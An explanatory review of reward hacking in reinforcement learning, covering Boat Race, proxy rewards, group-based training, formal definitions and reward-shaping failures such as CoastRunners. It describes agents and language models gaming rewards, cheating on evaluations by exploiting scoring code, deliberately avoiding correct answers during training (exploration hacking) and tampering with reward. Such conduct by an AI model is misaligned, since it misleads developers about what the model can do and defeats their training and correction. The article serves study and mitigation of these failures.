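# Reward hacking through shortcuts: how task difficulty and limited exploration lead agents to score well and behave unsafely

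## Rewards, intentions and exploration

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system scores well on the measure used to train it but fails at the task its designers intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for an office free of messes and disables its own vision so that it won't find any. The problem occurs mainly in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that rates the result, and gradually learns to favour actions that bring higher numbers. Researchers have long used this method for games and robots, and AI companies now also use it to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, on mathematics problems and programming tasks.

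Training can only strengthen a behaviour that the agent has already tried, and the behaviour designers want is often harder to find than a shortcut that earns the same score. So the difficulty of the task and how widely the agent explores can both affect which of the two it learns.

### How an agent learns from reward

Boat Race, a toy example, introduces most of the vocabulary. It comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments that the AI company DeepMind built on grids like chessboards. The track is a ring of eight cells around a wall. The four corner cells are plain, and the four cells between them have arrows pointing clockwise. A boat starts in the top-left corner, and its designers want it to sail clockwise laps as fast as it can.

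The *state* is the situation in which the agent chooses, here the cell the boat occupies. An *action* is one of the available choices: left, right, up or down. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses its actions. It assigns each action a probability, so the same policy can choose different actions in the same state. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy. In Boat Race, it lasts 100 steps. Each step brings a reward, possibly a negative one, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over a rollout. Training runs the policy many times and adjusts the network so that actions that led to high returns become more probable.

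*Exploration* means trying different behaviours during training, from which the agent learns which ones are rewarded. It matters because most training methods can only strengthen behaviour that has occurred. If no rollout contains a lap, the agent gets no evidence about how much reward a lap would bring.

The same terms apply to language models. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A rollout may be a full answer to a mathematics question, or an hour of work in which the model edits files and runs programs.

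### Proxy reward and intended objective

Training computes a *proxy reward*, which stands in for the *intended objective*. The intended objective is what the designer wants, including safety conditions that nobody wrote down. Amodei and colleagues described a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but a room holds many things that a robot could break, and listing them all may not be feasible.

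A *loophole* is a place where behaviour that fails the intended objective still earns proxy reward. A *shortcut* is behaviour that uses a loophole to earn proxy reward with less work than the intended behaviour needs. Reward hacking means earning proxy reward through a shortcut while failing the intended objective.

Boat Race has a loophole that lets the boat earn as much by moving back and forth as by completing laps. Each step subtracts 1 point, and entering an arrow tile in the direction of its arrow adds 3. A clockwise lap takes eight steps and enters four arrow tiles, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = +4. The boat can instead move right onto the first arrow tile, back left to the corner, and repeat. The step back loses the usual point but has no other penalty, so each pair of steps earns 3 − 2 = +1, and eight steps also earn +4.

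| Behaviour over eight steps | Arrow tiles entered clockwise | Proxy reward | Net clockwise moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clockwise lap | 4 | +4 | 8 |
| Stepping on and off one arrow tile | 4 | +4 | 0 |
| One anticlockwise lap | 0 | −8 | −8 |

From the starting corner, the lap and the back-and-forth loop earn the same reward at every step, not just the same total. Both produce +2, −1, +2, −1 for as long as the rollout lasts. Many training methods discount later rewards, counting them slightly less than early ones, but this cannot separate two identical sequences. No other behaviour can earn more. Arrow tiles alternate with plain corners, so the boat can enter an arrow tile at most every second step, which limits the total to +50 over 100 steps. The lap and the loop both reach that limit, so an agent that maximised this reward perfectly could end up with either.

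The loop requires the policy to choose the correct action in two cells and the lap requires it in eight, which makes the loop a shortcut in the sense above. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on the grid for a million steps each, or 10,000 full rollouts. Both learned to collect high reward and went back and forth instead of racing. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) needed well-behaved boats for a different experiment, so it trained them on actual progress around the track, on the grounds that an agent with only the proxy reward finds the exploit by itself.

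A task's *score order* is whether the intended behaviour earns more proxy reward than the shortcut, the same, or less. In Boat Race the two earn the same, which makes it a clean illustration but also a special case, since in a task where the intended behaviour scores higher, an agent that searched well enough would have a reason to abandon the shortcut.

### Observed and hidden reward

The last column of the table shows how researchers can study reward hacking under controlled conditions. Each environment in the suite has a reward that the agent observes and a performance function that it never sees, which measures what the designers want. In Boat Race, DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, the public code for the suite, computes this second score by adding 1 for a clockwise move and subtracting 1 for an anticlockwise one. According to a comment in the code, the right solution is to go clockwise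 around the grid, "but other solutions get the same reward".

An experimenter can train an agent on the observed reward, plot both rewards, and see when they diverge. Over a full 100-step rollout, the looping boat has an observed return of +50 and a hidden return of 0, while the racing boat has +50 and +100. The method also covers safety conditions, as in another environment of the suite where the agent must push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The observed reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly, while the hidden score also subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where it can't be pushed back out.

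Leike and colleagues raised the objection that their test is unfair because it grades the agent on something it had no means of knowing. The boat, for example, cannot know that stepping back and forth is not an equally valid way to earn the reward. They answered that designers will make such mistakes in real systems too, and that an agent which follows a faulty objective to the letter is dangerous whether or not anyone blames it. That seems right as far as it goes, but it means that a failure on these tests is evidence that the training method has no protection against a flawed reward, rather than evidence that the agent misunderstood anything.

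The method only works when someone can write down the intended objective exactly, which is possible for a boat on eight cells but mostly impossible elsewhere. If designers could write it down, they would usually train the agent on it. The hidden score also combines task success and safety into one number, so an agent that does nothing and harms nothing can rank below one that reaches its goal unsafely. The design has remained in use despite these limits, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) applies it to language models.

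### Sparse and dense reward

Rewards also differ in how often they arrive. A *sparse* reward comes rarely, typically only when the whole task is done, while a *dense* reward also comes for partial progress. Suppose a task needs eight correct choices in a row, with four options each time, and gives a reward only at the end. A policy that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 4⁸ = 65,536 attempts, and all other attempts earn nothing, however many correct choices they contain. If the designer also rewards each correct choice, one attempt in four earns something at the first step, and learning can start from there.

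The arrow tiles in Boat Race give partial rewards of this kind. They guide the boat towards completing a lap, but they also create a loophole, because the boat can collect them in a loop without ever finishing one. Rewarding only a finished lap would close the loophole, but the agent would get its reward signal later and less often.

Developers of language models face the same choice. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, compared a reward at the end of each mathematical solution with a reward after every reasoning step, and found that the step-by-step version gave better results. The company's later *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) nevertheless returned to sparse rewards for its reasoning tasks, scoring only the final answer and the output format. Accuracy on a hard school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model could learn from sparse rewards because it already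 solved about one problem in six; if it had solved none, it would have had no correct answers to learn from.

### How group-based training works

Both DeepSeek models were trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) notes that methods in this family have since been used to train powerful open-source language models, and many of the experiments on reward hacking in such models use them.

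The idea is simple. The algorithm gives the model one task and samples several rollouts, the group. It scores each rollout and computes the group's average. Rollouts above the average become more probable and rollouts below it become less probable. Then it moves on to further tasks and repeats the process with the updated model. In symbols, a rollout with reward $r_i$ receives the *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

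where $G$ is the size of the group and the denominator is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. Take eight attempts at a programming task, with reward 1 for the single attempt that passes the tests and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.125. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so the update pushes hard towards the one success and gently away from the seven failures. Two further terms in the formula for the update limit how far the model can move at once and how far it can stray from an earlier version of itself.

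When the reward comes only at the end of a rollout, every token in it receives the same advantage. Training therefore makes sensible steps in failed attempts less likely and dishonest steps in successful attempts more likely.

The update also compares each rollout only with others in its group. In a group of eight Boat Race rollouts, for example, seven boats might wander while one steps back and forth on an arrow tile. The looping boat has the highest return, so the update favours looping. If one of the others had sailed laps, it would have earned the same return and been reinforced equally. But the update can't reinforce laps that were never sampled, however good they would have been.

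A group of rollouts that all receive the same reward provides no learning signal, because every reward equals the group average. For a task that the model solves with probability $p$, *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) gives the chance of this as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, the probability that all $G$ attempts succeed plus the probability that all fail. The exception is when the reward depends on more than success. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026), a group of successes could still provide a signal because the rollouts could differ in length, while a group of failures gave no update.

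### What "too little exploration" can mean

People who blame reward hacking on too little exploration may mean different kinds of shortage, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

The simplest shortage is too few rollouts. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, then by the formula above a group of eight rollouts contains no success, and so gives no signal, about 66% of the time. With 16 rollouts this falls to 44%, and with 64 to 4%. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 solutions per question and *DeepSeek-R1* sampled 16. *Knowledge in the Harness* varied the number with difficulty, from 5 rollouts for tasks the agent had always solved to 16 for tasks it had always failed. Of 112 tasks that the agent failed in all four trial runs, 70 produced at least one success and one failure in the first pass of training. Some of that may be because the model improved during the pass, but much of it is probably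 due to the larger number of tries.

More rollouts help far less when they are all alike. Training lowers a policy's *entropy*, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over the options, and can lower it too far. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the model put ever more probability on the phrasings and first guesses it already produced most often. The rollouts in each group began to look the same, their rewards stopped differing, and learning stalled. The end point is *lock-in*, where a policy samples one behaviour so often that the alternatives no longer appear in training. If a policy produces the same behaviour in 99.9% of its rollouts, a group of 64 has about a 6% chance of containing anything else, and a 50% chance would take nearly 700 rollouts.

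The length of each attempt can also limit exploration. A seven-step rollout in Boat Race would be too short to complete a lap, however many rollouts the experimenter ran, while moving back and forth would earn reward from the first step. For language models, the limit is usually a cap on tokens or actions. Late in training the reasoning-only version of R1, DeepSeek raised the cap from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both the length of the answers and the model's performance jumped.

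Long attempts are not necessarily varied, though. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trained agents to do online research, warns that a policy whose entropy has collapsed can still produce long attempts with many searches and tool calls while following nearly the same strategy each time.

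## What counts as reward hacking

Researchers have defined reward hacking in several ways, and some cases meet one definition but not another. Some definitions apply to a single piece of behaviour, some to a pair of reward functions, and some to the outcome of a training run. The choice of definition affects any evidence about difficulty and exploration, because agents make more honest mistakes on harder tasks, and a loose definition counts those as hacks.

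### Informal definitions

Amodei and colleagues described reward hacking as a clever, "easy" solution that formally maximises the objective but perverts the designer's intent. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for how much bleach it uses may pour bleach down the drain. The definition also covers an agent that interferes with the sensor counting its score.

The term "reward hacking" excludes several other kinds of accident. A robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box also has a faulty objective, but Amodei and colleagues classed this as a negative side effect because the robot does move the box and the damage is incidental. They also set apart accidents where the objective is correct but the agent goes wrong because it had too little training data or the data were unrepresentative.

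Reward hacks are hard to separate from side effects. A robot that goes straight through a vase the designer wants intact earns full reward with less work than a careful robot, so its route is a shortcut in the sense used here. Later definitions mostly compare the reward with everything the designer wants, so they put the vase and bleach examples in the same category.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term more broadly, as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In its main example, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. The "specification" includes the training environment as well as the reward,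 so the definition also covers a simulated robot that exploited a physics bug to slide along the ground with its legs hooked together. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from badly constrained environments, but calls the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment together specify the task.

Krakovna and colleagues also admitted that they had no objective way to tell specification gaming from welcome creativity. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts with move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, just as specification gaming can surprise people, but the move helped to win the game. The difference is whether the designers wanted the result, which an observer can't judge from the behaviour and the score alone.

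### When a pair of rewards is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. It applies to a pair of reward functions, the proxy reward and the *true reward*, which is a numerical version of the intended objective. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average return of a policy $\pi$ under each. The pair is *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

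$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from one policy to the other raises one reward and lowers the other. If the set contains no two policies like this, the pair of rewards is *unhackable*, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward can never reduce the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the robot earns proxy reward only for cleaning the attic.

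| What the robot cleans | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| All three rooms | 1 | 3 |

A robot that switches from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic gains a point of proxy reward and loses a point of true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The tie between the attic and the whole house wouldn't make it hackable, because the definition requires the two rewards to disagree strictly. Boat Race also has a tie, since the perfect lap and the back-and-forth loop both earn +50 on the proxy. Its rewards are hackable because of a different pair of policies. A boat that wastes its first two steps against the wall and then sails laps earns +47 on the proxy and +98 on the hidden score. Switching to the loop would gain 3 points of proxy reward and lose 98 points of hidden score.

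Some simplified rewards are safe in the cleaning example. If the robot also earns a point for the bedroom, no selection of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The proxy can also leave out small differences in importance. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of 1 point per room is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is hackable, because the kitchen alone is worth more than the other two rooms together.

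These proxies are safe only if the robot must either always clean a given room or never clean it. Suppose it can also choose at random, and the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time averages 0.5 points of proxy reward and 1.5 of true reward. A robot that cleans only the attic gets 1 point of each. The two rewards now rank these robots in opposite orders, so this pair of rewards is hackable again.

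### The unhackability theorem

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this failure. It assumes an environment with finitely many states and actions, where the agent can reach every state and rewards depend only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an *open set*, roughly a policy together with every small change to its action probabilities. Under these assumptions, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return.

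Two reward functions can disagree about which of two policies is better, even within a small open set of policies, because return is linear. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for each action in each state multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting less. If these frequencies are treated as coordinates, each reward function has one direction in which return rises fastest. When two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises return under one and lowers it under the other. An open set allows small steps in every direction, so it always contains a pair of policies on which these reward functions disagree. The only exceptions are reward functions with the same direction, which rank policies identically.

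Skalse and colleagues showed that the theorem still holds if the set contains only policies whose return is within some small margin of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. It doesn't apply to finite sets, such as the set of all policies in these environments that always choose the same action in the same state. For any finite set with at least two policies that differ in what they visit, there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy that doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

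Reinforcement learning normally trains policies that choose actions probabilistically, which suggests that almost every proxy in use is hackable. The theorem doesn't quite prove this for language models. A language model has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are texts it could face, so it may not be able to represent every small change to its action probabilities. Skalse and colleagues called their account of infinite policy sets without an open subset incomplete, and gave one example that allows an unhackable simplification and one that doesn't.

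They also acknowledged that their definition is "arguably too strict". It makes no assumption about how training moves through the set of policies, so a single pair of misranked policies makes a proxy hackable, however unlikely training is to find them. It is also symmetric, so it counts behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward as evidence of a problem. Their example was a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. This is very unlikely, and a proxy that fails to reward it poses no great danger. The definition also ignores the possibility that a designer may optimise only a little, for example by stopping training early. They left the question of when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation to future work.

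So the theorem rules out a certain kind of guarantee. It doesn't predict that a given agent will hack its reward. It also doesn't show whether more exploration makes hacking more likely, because the definition doesn't include exploration.

### Proxies that stop correlating

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it seems to work in ordinary circumstances. Their definition therefore includes a *reference policy* that represents ordinary behaviour, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a correlation of $r > 0$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

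One of their examples is a traffic simulator where the proxy is average speed. With human drivers, higher average speed usually means shorter journeys. The trained policy made self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely. Average speed rose and the true reward collapsed. Human drivers almost never stop for good on a ramp, so the correlation under human driving could not show what would happen when cars did.

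Unlike the definition of Skalse and colleagues, this one takes account of what training produces. But its threshold can exclude obvious shortcuts. If the reference policy in Boat Race moves at random, it goes clockwise and anticlockwise equally often, so its hidden score averages 0. The looping boat also scores 0, which is no lower than the reference, so its behavior doesn't count as reward hacking. The same loop would clearly count if the reference were a competent racer. A coding model that solves 30% of its tasks honestly before training, and afterwards solves 35% honestly and fakes another 40%, would also fall outside the definition if the true reward were the number of honest solutions.

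### Staying close to the reference policy

The definition suggests that hacks occur where the correlation breaks down. If it breaks down in situations that the reference policy rarely visits, then penalizing the agent for visiting those situations should prevent hacks.

Laidlaw and colleagues made this precise with a lower bound on the true reward. Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the new policy's gains over the reference policy, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Let $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measure how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from the reference policy's. It is the average, over the new policy's visits, of the ratio between the two policies' frequencies, minus 1. Provided that the new policy never goes anywhere the reference policy never goes,

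$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The bound follows from rescaling both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then equals $r$ times the true reward plus a remainder that has variance $1-r^2$ and is uncorrelated with the true reward. The gain in proxy reward is therefore $r$ times the gain in true reward plus whatever the new policy gains from the remainder. Because the remainder averages zero under the reference policy, the new policy can gain from it only by changing what it visits, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that gain to the square root in the formula. Subtracting this limit from the proxy gain and dividing by $r$ gives the bound.

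When the correlation is 0.8 and a policy has raised the proxy by one standard deviation, the bound on the true reward depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference. If $\chi^2$ is 1.44, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.35 standard deviations. If the policy has moved much further and $\chi^2$ is 9, the bound falls to −1, so the true reward may have dropped by one standard deviation.

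The remedy is to train on the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with a larger penalty when the correlation is weaker. Chatbot developers already do something similar, but they usually penalise changes in action probabilities, measured by KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues argued that this penalty can miss the problem in longer tasks. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step barely differs from the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose gradually moves far outside the healthy range. Their $\chi^2$ penalty applies to the states the policy reaches, so it increases as glucose drifts. KL divergence also grows more slowly than $\chi^2$ as behaviour becomes more unusual.

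The experiments support the argument. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs in three of the five settings, and higher is better. In the chatbot setting, the "true" reward came from a larger preference model and the proxy reward came from a smaller one.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
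| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | not run |

Without a penalty, the policy did far worse than the reference in every setting. With the $\chi^2$ penalty, it did nearly as well as a policy trained on the true reward in the traffic and insulin settings. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalising actions and penalising visits are equivalent, so the improvement there comes only from replacing KL with $\chi^2$. In a pandemic simulation, the policy with the best penalty scored −10.24, still far below the −2.65 achieved by training on the true reward. These figures somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because they use whichever penalty strength gave the highest true reward, and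 a designer who could measure the true reward would have little need for a proxy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, built on this work. Many different true rewards can have the same correlation with a given proxy, and a designer doesn't know which is the real one. Their method therefore looks for the policy that does best under the worst of them:

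$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}_{\text{corr}}} J(\pi, R),$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{\text{corr}}$ is the set of all rewards with correlation $r$ to the proxy under the reference policy. They solved the inner minimisation exactly. In the notation above, the worst case is

$$r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}.$$

The main change is the subtraction under the second root. Some of the policy's departure from the reference is just visiting situations with high proxy reward more often, and the method doesn't penalise that part. In the numerical example, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.35 to 0.40, and the possible loss shrinks from 1 to about 0.90.

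Liu and colleagues reported better worst-case returns than the earlier method in all their environments, while true reward stayed competitive. This is encouraging but not very surprising, since their method maximises worst-case return. They also found that policies from the earlier method still visited some situations the reference policy never reached, where no correlation offers protection. This happened because the network that estimates how unusual a situation is had received too little training. More training reduced these visits.

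Both methods need a value for $r$, which nobody can measure without the true reward. Liu and colleagues searched over several values and chose ones between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the environment. Both methods also need a reference policy that already does something useful. They discourage behaviour that the reference policy never shows, including better solutions as well as hacks, so they also limit exploration somewhat.

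### Cheating outside training

All these definitions assume that the agent was trained on the reward in question. The online post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* makes this explicit by treating reward hacking, in the training-based sense, as a joint property of a model, its training reward and the true reward, which means the model's behaviour alone is not enough to diagnose it.

Many people now use "reward hacking" for any cheating on a task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from an organisation that tests advanced AI models, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code during evaluations, where they received no reward for their scores. In a footnote quoted by a commenter on *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, METR treats this as evidence that the models learned to cheat in training and carried the habit into evaluations. That inference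 is plausible, but a test of how exploration affects hacking has to look at the training itself. NIST, the US standards agency, ties "reward hacking" to training and writes of models that "cheat" on evaluations, which seems the clearer usage.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, adds that "reward hacking" covers several distinct mechanisms, such as exploiting visible tests and manipulating the environment a program runs in. It warns against combining them into one rate.

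### Similar failures

Incompetence can produce the same numbers as reward hacking. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task where an agent matches orders with delivery records and sees a score for the share of orders marked complete. In one scripted run, the agent worked through all six orders, made mistakes in three and marked them all complete. In another, it did only three orders, all correctly, but marked all six complete. Both runs had a score of 100% and real progress of 50%. Kezendirane distinguished them by undoing the suspected manipulation and recalculating the score. The second run's score fell to 50%, while the first run's stayed at 100% because it contained no manipulation to undo.

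In 60 unscripted runs with a small language model, 14 contained an attempt at a known exploit, while 29 were honest failures whose score exceeded real progress. Measuring hacking only by the gap between score and real progress would therefore have flagged about twice as many mistakes as exploits. The study was small and covered a single task, and Kezendirane acknowledges that its labels can't separate a deliberate shortcut from confusion. Other evidence sometimes can, as when the models METR tested showed that they knew their behaviour wasn't what users wanted. None of the formal definitions requires such knowledge, which the boat in Boat Race lacks.

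*Goal misgeneralisation* can occur even when the reward is right in every situation that arises in training. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching an exit that is always at the right-hand end of a corridor. It may learn to go right, and keep doing so in a building where the exit is on the left. The agent found no loophole during training. A better reward would not have changed what it learned, but more varied corridors might have. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking, but the two are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies.

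*Reward tampering* means corrupting the process that produces the reward, for instance by changing a sensor or the memory that stores the score. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking. They note that the line between tampering and other hacks is imprecise, because a designer could in principle write a reward that penalises tampering, and an agent that tampered would then earn a low score.

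*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines exploration hacking as an agent strategically altering its exploration during training to influence the result. A model might avoid correct answers that it could give, so that training never reinforces them. The formal definition requires that the model hardly ever produces the behaviour the developer wants, even though it is capable of it. Reward hacking need not be intentional and always brings high reward, while exploration hacking is intentional and usually means giving up reward. The two can overlap when a model deliberately samples only those high-scoring behaviours that suit its preferences. A policy that gets stuck on a shortcut because it never found anything else isn't exploration hacking, even though its rollouts may look the same.

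### Three hard cases

Suppose an agent in training has to solve a mathematics problem, finds a file with the answer in its working folder and copies it. No instruction forbids this. *EvalSafetyGap* mentions cached answers among the exploits that METR has reported, so the case is realistic. Whether the copying is a hack depends on the purpose of the task, because the intended objective includes conditions that nobody wrote down. If a user only wanted the answer, looking it up was sensible, and no definition counts it as a hack. But if the developer wanted the model to learn mathematics, copying is a shortcut and meets the definitions of both Amodei and Krakovna. Under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, the result oddly depends on how often the model copies. A model that copies every answer is reward hacking because it does worse than its reference policy at solving problems, but one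 that copies only when it is stuck may solve as many problems as before, in which case it isn't.

Suppose an agent misunderstands how to round negative numbers, but its program passes all the visible tests because none of them contains a negative number. Krakovna and colleagues' wording seems to include this case, since the program satisfies the literal specification but fails to achieve the intended outcome. Under the definition used here it isn't reward hacking, because the agent did roughly the work that a correct solution needs and saved no effort. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the tests are a hackable proxy, but that definition doesn't classify single attempts. Training, however, reinforces the faulty program exactly as it would a correct one. After many such tasks, the policy may stop handling untested cases altogether, in which case it has learned a shortcut that began as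 a misunderstanding.

Finally, imagine an agent that earns reward for freeing disk space. It could free the most by deleting the only backup, which the designer wants to keep. The agent wrongly takes its instructions to cover only temporary files, so it deletes those and leaves the backup alone. This isn't reward hacking under any of the definitions, but the reward is still hackable. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a poor algorithm may stay closer to the intended outcome than a good one because it fails to find the loophole. Group-based training would probably remove the protection that the misreading provides. If one rollout in the group reads the instructions correctly and deletes the backup, it gets the highest reward, and the update that corrects the misreading also teaches the agent to delete backups.

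## How rewards come to leave loopholes

Designers write proxy rewards because they often can't train an agent directly on the outcome they want. Sometimes nobody can measure that outcome, and sometimes the agent would achieve it too rarely to learn from it. In both cases the designer rewards something a computer can count instead, and loopholes come from the difference between that substitute and the intended outcome.

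*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a video recommender meant to improve its users' well-being. Engineers have no good way to measure well-being, so they count clicks or minutes watched instead. YouTube overemphasised watch time, which harmed user satisfaction.

In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but agents almost never win, so researchers usually train them on the game's score, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends a level. According to *AI Finds A Way*, many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed in the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters instead of descending.

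### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues sort faulty proxies by how they differ from the intended objective, and illustrate each kind with road traffic.

*Misweighting* means the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. Suppose a city wants short journeys but also wants cars to accelerate less to cut carbon emissions. If the proxy gives acceleration too little weight, the trained cars will emit too much carbon to make journeys slightly faster.

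*Ontological misspecification* means that the proxy uses the wrong concept. Congestion, for example, could be measured by journey time or by average speed, but a higher average speed doesn't always mean shorter journeys. Suppose nine cars are on a motorway and a tenth is waiting on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, all ten slow down to 80 km/h. If it stops for good, the other nine can drive at 100 km/h, and the average over all ten is higher, at 90 km/h, even though one driver never arrives. This is why the self-driving cars in the traffic simulator described earlier blocked the on-ramps.

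A proxy has the wrong *scope* if it measures the right thing in too small an area or over too short a time. A city that can't afford to monitor every road might monitor speed only on its highways, and a system trained on those readings could push congestion onto local streets.

Wrong weights may be the least dangerous of the three. Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty proxies. True reward dropped with three of the four that had the wrong concept and with one of the four that had the wrong weights. Nine proxies are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the cleaning-robot example from Skalse and colleagues, where a proxy could leave out small differences in importance without harm.

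These categories overlap. Leaving out a consideration is the same as giving it a weight of zero, yet Pan and colleagues class a pandemic policy that ignores political cost as having the wrong concept. The categories are probably more useful for checking a reward before training than for sorting failures afterwards.

### Paying for progress

When a reward is sparse, designers often add smaller rewards for progress towards the real goal, which is called *reward shaping*. The arrow tiles in Boat Race are an example. They create a loophole because an agent can collect the smaller rewards again and again, and the same loophole appears in larger tasks.

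In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Adding up the rewards explains the circles. Suppose the agent earned one point for each metre it moved closer to a distant goal and lost none for moving away. Each lap of a circle with a radius of 20 metres would earn about 40 points, because half the lap would bring the bicycle about 40 metres closer. After 25 laps the agent would have earned as much as it could by riding straight to a goal a kilometre away, and it could keep circling to earn more.

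OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of this kind, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score points by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI trained the agent on the score, assuming that it would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

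The loop scores higher than the intended route in CoastRunners, whereas the two tie in Boat Race. A CoastRunners agent that had discovered both would still have a reason to return to the lagoon, so more exploration of the course wouldn't have fixed the problem and might only have helped the agent find the lagoon sooner.

The loophole came from the combination of the score and the course's layout. *AI Finds A Way* argues that the agent would probably not have circled forever if the course had no lagoon or the targets had been in slightly different places. Rewarding an agent for collecting items along a path is a reasonable way to encourage it to follow the path, unless the items reappear after being collected.

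The same thing happened in a benchmark built on the strategy game StarCraft II, where teams of agents fight small battles. Its designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including any shields. One of the game's armies has shields that regenerate, and agents facing it learned to spare enemies they could have destroyed, wait for the shields to recover, and damage the shields again.

Designers keep shaping rewards despite these failures because it speeds up learning. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers it reviewed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still describes it as effective, but warns that it can change which behaviour the reward favours.

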